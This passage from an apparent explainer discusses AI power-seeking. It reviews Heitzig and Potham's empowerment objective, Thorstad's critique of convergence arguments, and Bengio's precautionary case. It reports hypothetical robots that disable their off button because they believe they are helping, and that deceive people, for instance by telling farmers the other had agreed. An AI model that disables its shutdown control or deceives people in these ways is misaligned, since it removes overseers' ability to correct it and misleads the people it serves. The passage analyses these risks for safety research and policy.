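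Heitzig and Potham aren't sure it is undesirable for the robot to disable the button, since it would do so only when that increased human power by their measure. But people most need the button when the measure is wrong or the robot has misjudged its own usefulness. A robot that wrongly believed it was helping would disable the button for the same reason as one that was helping.

The robot could also gain power by accident. If it did scientific research and told people everything it found, some of the results might make sense only to the robot. Or it might mislead people about one another. For example, to get two farmers to share a well so that both would have more water, it could tell each that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot when people hold false beliefs about how others will behave.

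An AI that serves many people must also decide whose power counts. In the 2025 version, each person adds a penalty of 1 divided by the sum of her squared chances. For someone with reliable options, this is 1 divided by the number of options. If two people have two options each, their penalties add up to 1. Leaving one person with a single option raises her penalty alone to 1, so no gain for the other person can make up for it.

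With three people, this protection fails. The penalties total 1.5 at the start. If one person loses her choice and the other two get five options each, the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. Designers can strengthen the protection by raising each penalty to a higher power. Under the 2026 paper's rule, the exponent would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against any gains to everyone else in a population of eight billion. The AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

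This approach depends on an accurate model of the world and of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce a convenient but false model, so that the AI thought it was empowering people when it wasn't. The AI's predictions could also change what people do, and Heitzig and Potham mention newer work by Bengio and colleagues on hypothetical questions as a possible remedy. They call for independent researchers to look for ways to break the approach. A company might object simply because it would rather increase the power of its customers and shareholders than everyone's.

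### Proof or precaution

Thorstad's criticism of the convergence argument affects how much governments should do. He mentions Britain's 2023 international summit on AI risk and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received. He thinks concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument, and that the leading defences of the power-seeking claim aren't strong enough.

He draws a similar conclusion about longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists consider AI the biggest threat to humanity's survival this century. If the case for that threat is weaker than they believe, poverty, global health, climate change and AI's present harms become relatively more important.

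He also wants people who warn about power-seeking to say what they mean by power and what they assume about a system's design, training and capacity to learn. These details would help regulators too. A law against "power-seeking AI" would be hard to apply, but officials could check whether a company had given an agent an open-ended goal and access to a bank account.

Bengio and colleagues argue that when an outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability well, developers should evaluate the risk carefully before they take it. They compare AI with geoengineering and with experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, where people have applied the same precautionary principle. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI. These opinions are weak evidence of the true probability,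 but they make it hard to claim that experts have ruled out the danger.

How strong the argument needs to be depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage and a safeguard would reduce its probability by 1 in 10,000, but only if the argument about power-seeking is correct. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to someone who is sure of the argument and $1 billion to someone who gives it a 10 percent chance. Even the doubter should accept a spending cap for agents that costs $100 million, but could reasonably reject a safeguard that costs $50 billion. (These figures leave out people who would never be born. Longtermists would count them, which could make even very expensive safeguards worthwhile.)

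Precaution can do harm if it delays medical discoveries, and Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI partly to avoid that harm. They also think only global coordination can end the race, because one cautious company or country may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Such coordination is hard to arrange while people disagree about whether the danger is real. Testing whether agents hoard power they can't use would take very little effort by comparison, and would provide some of the evidence about real systems that Thorstad finds missing.
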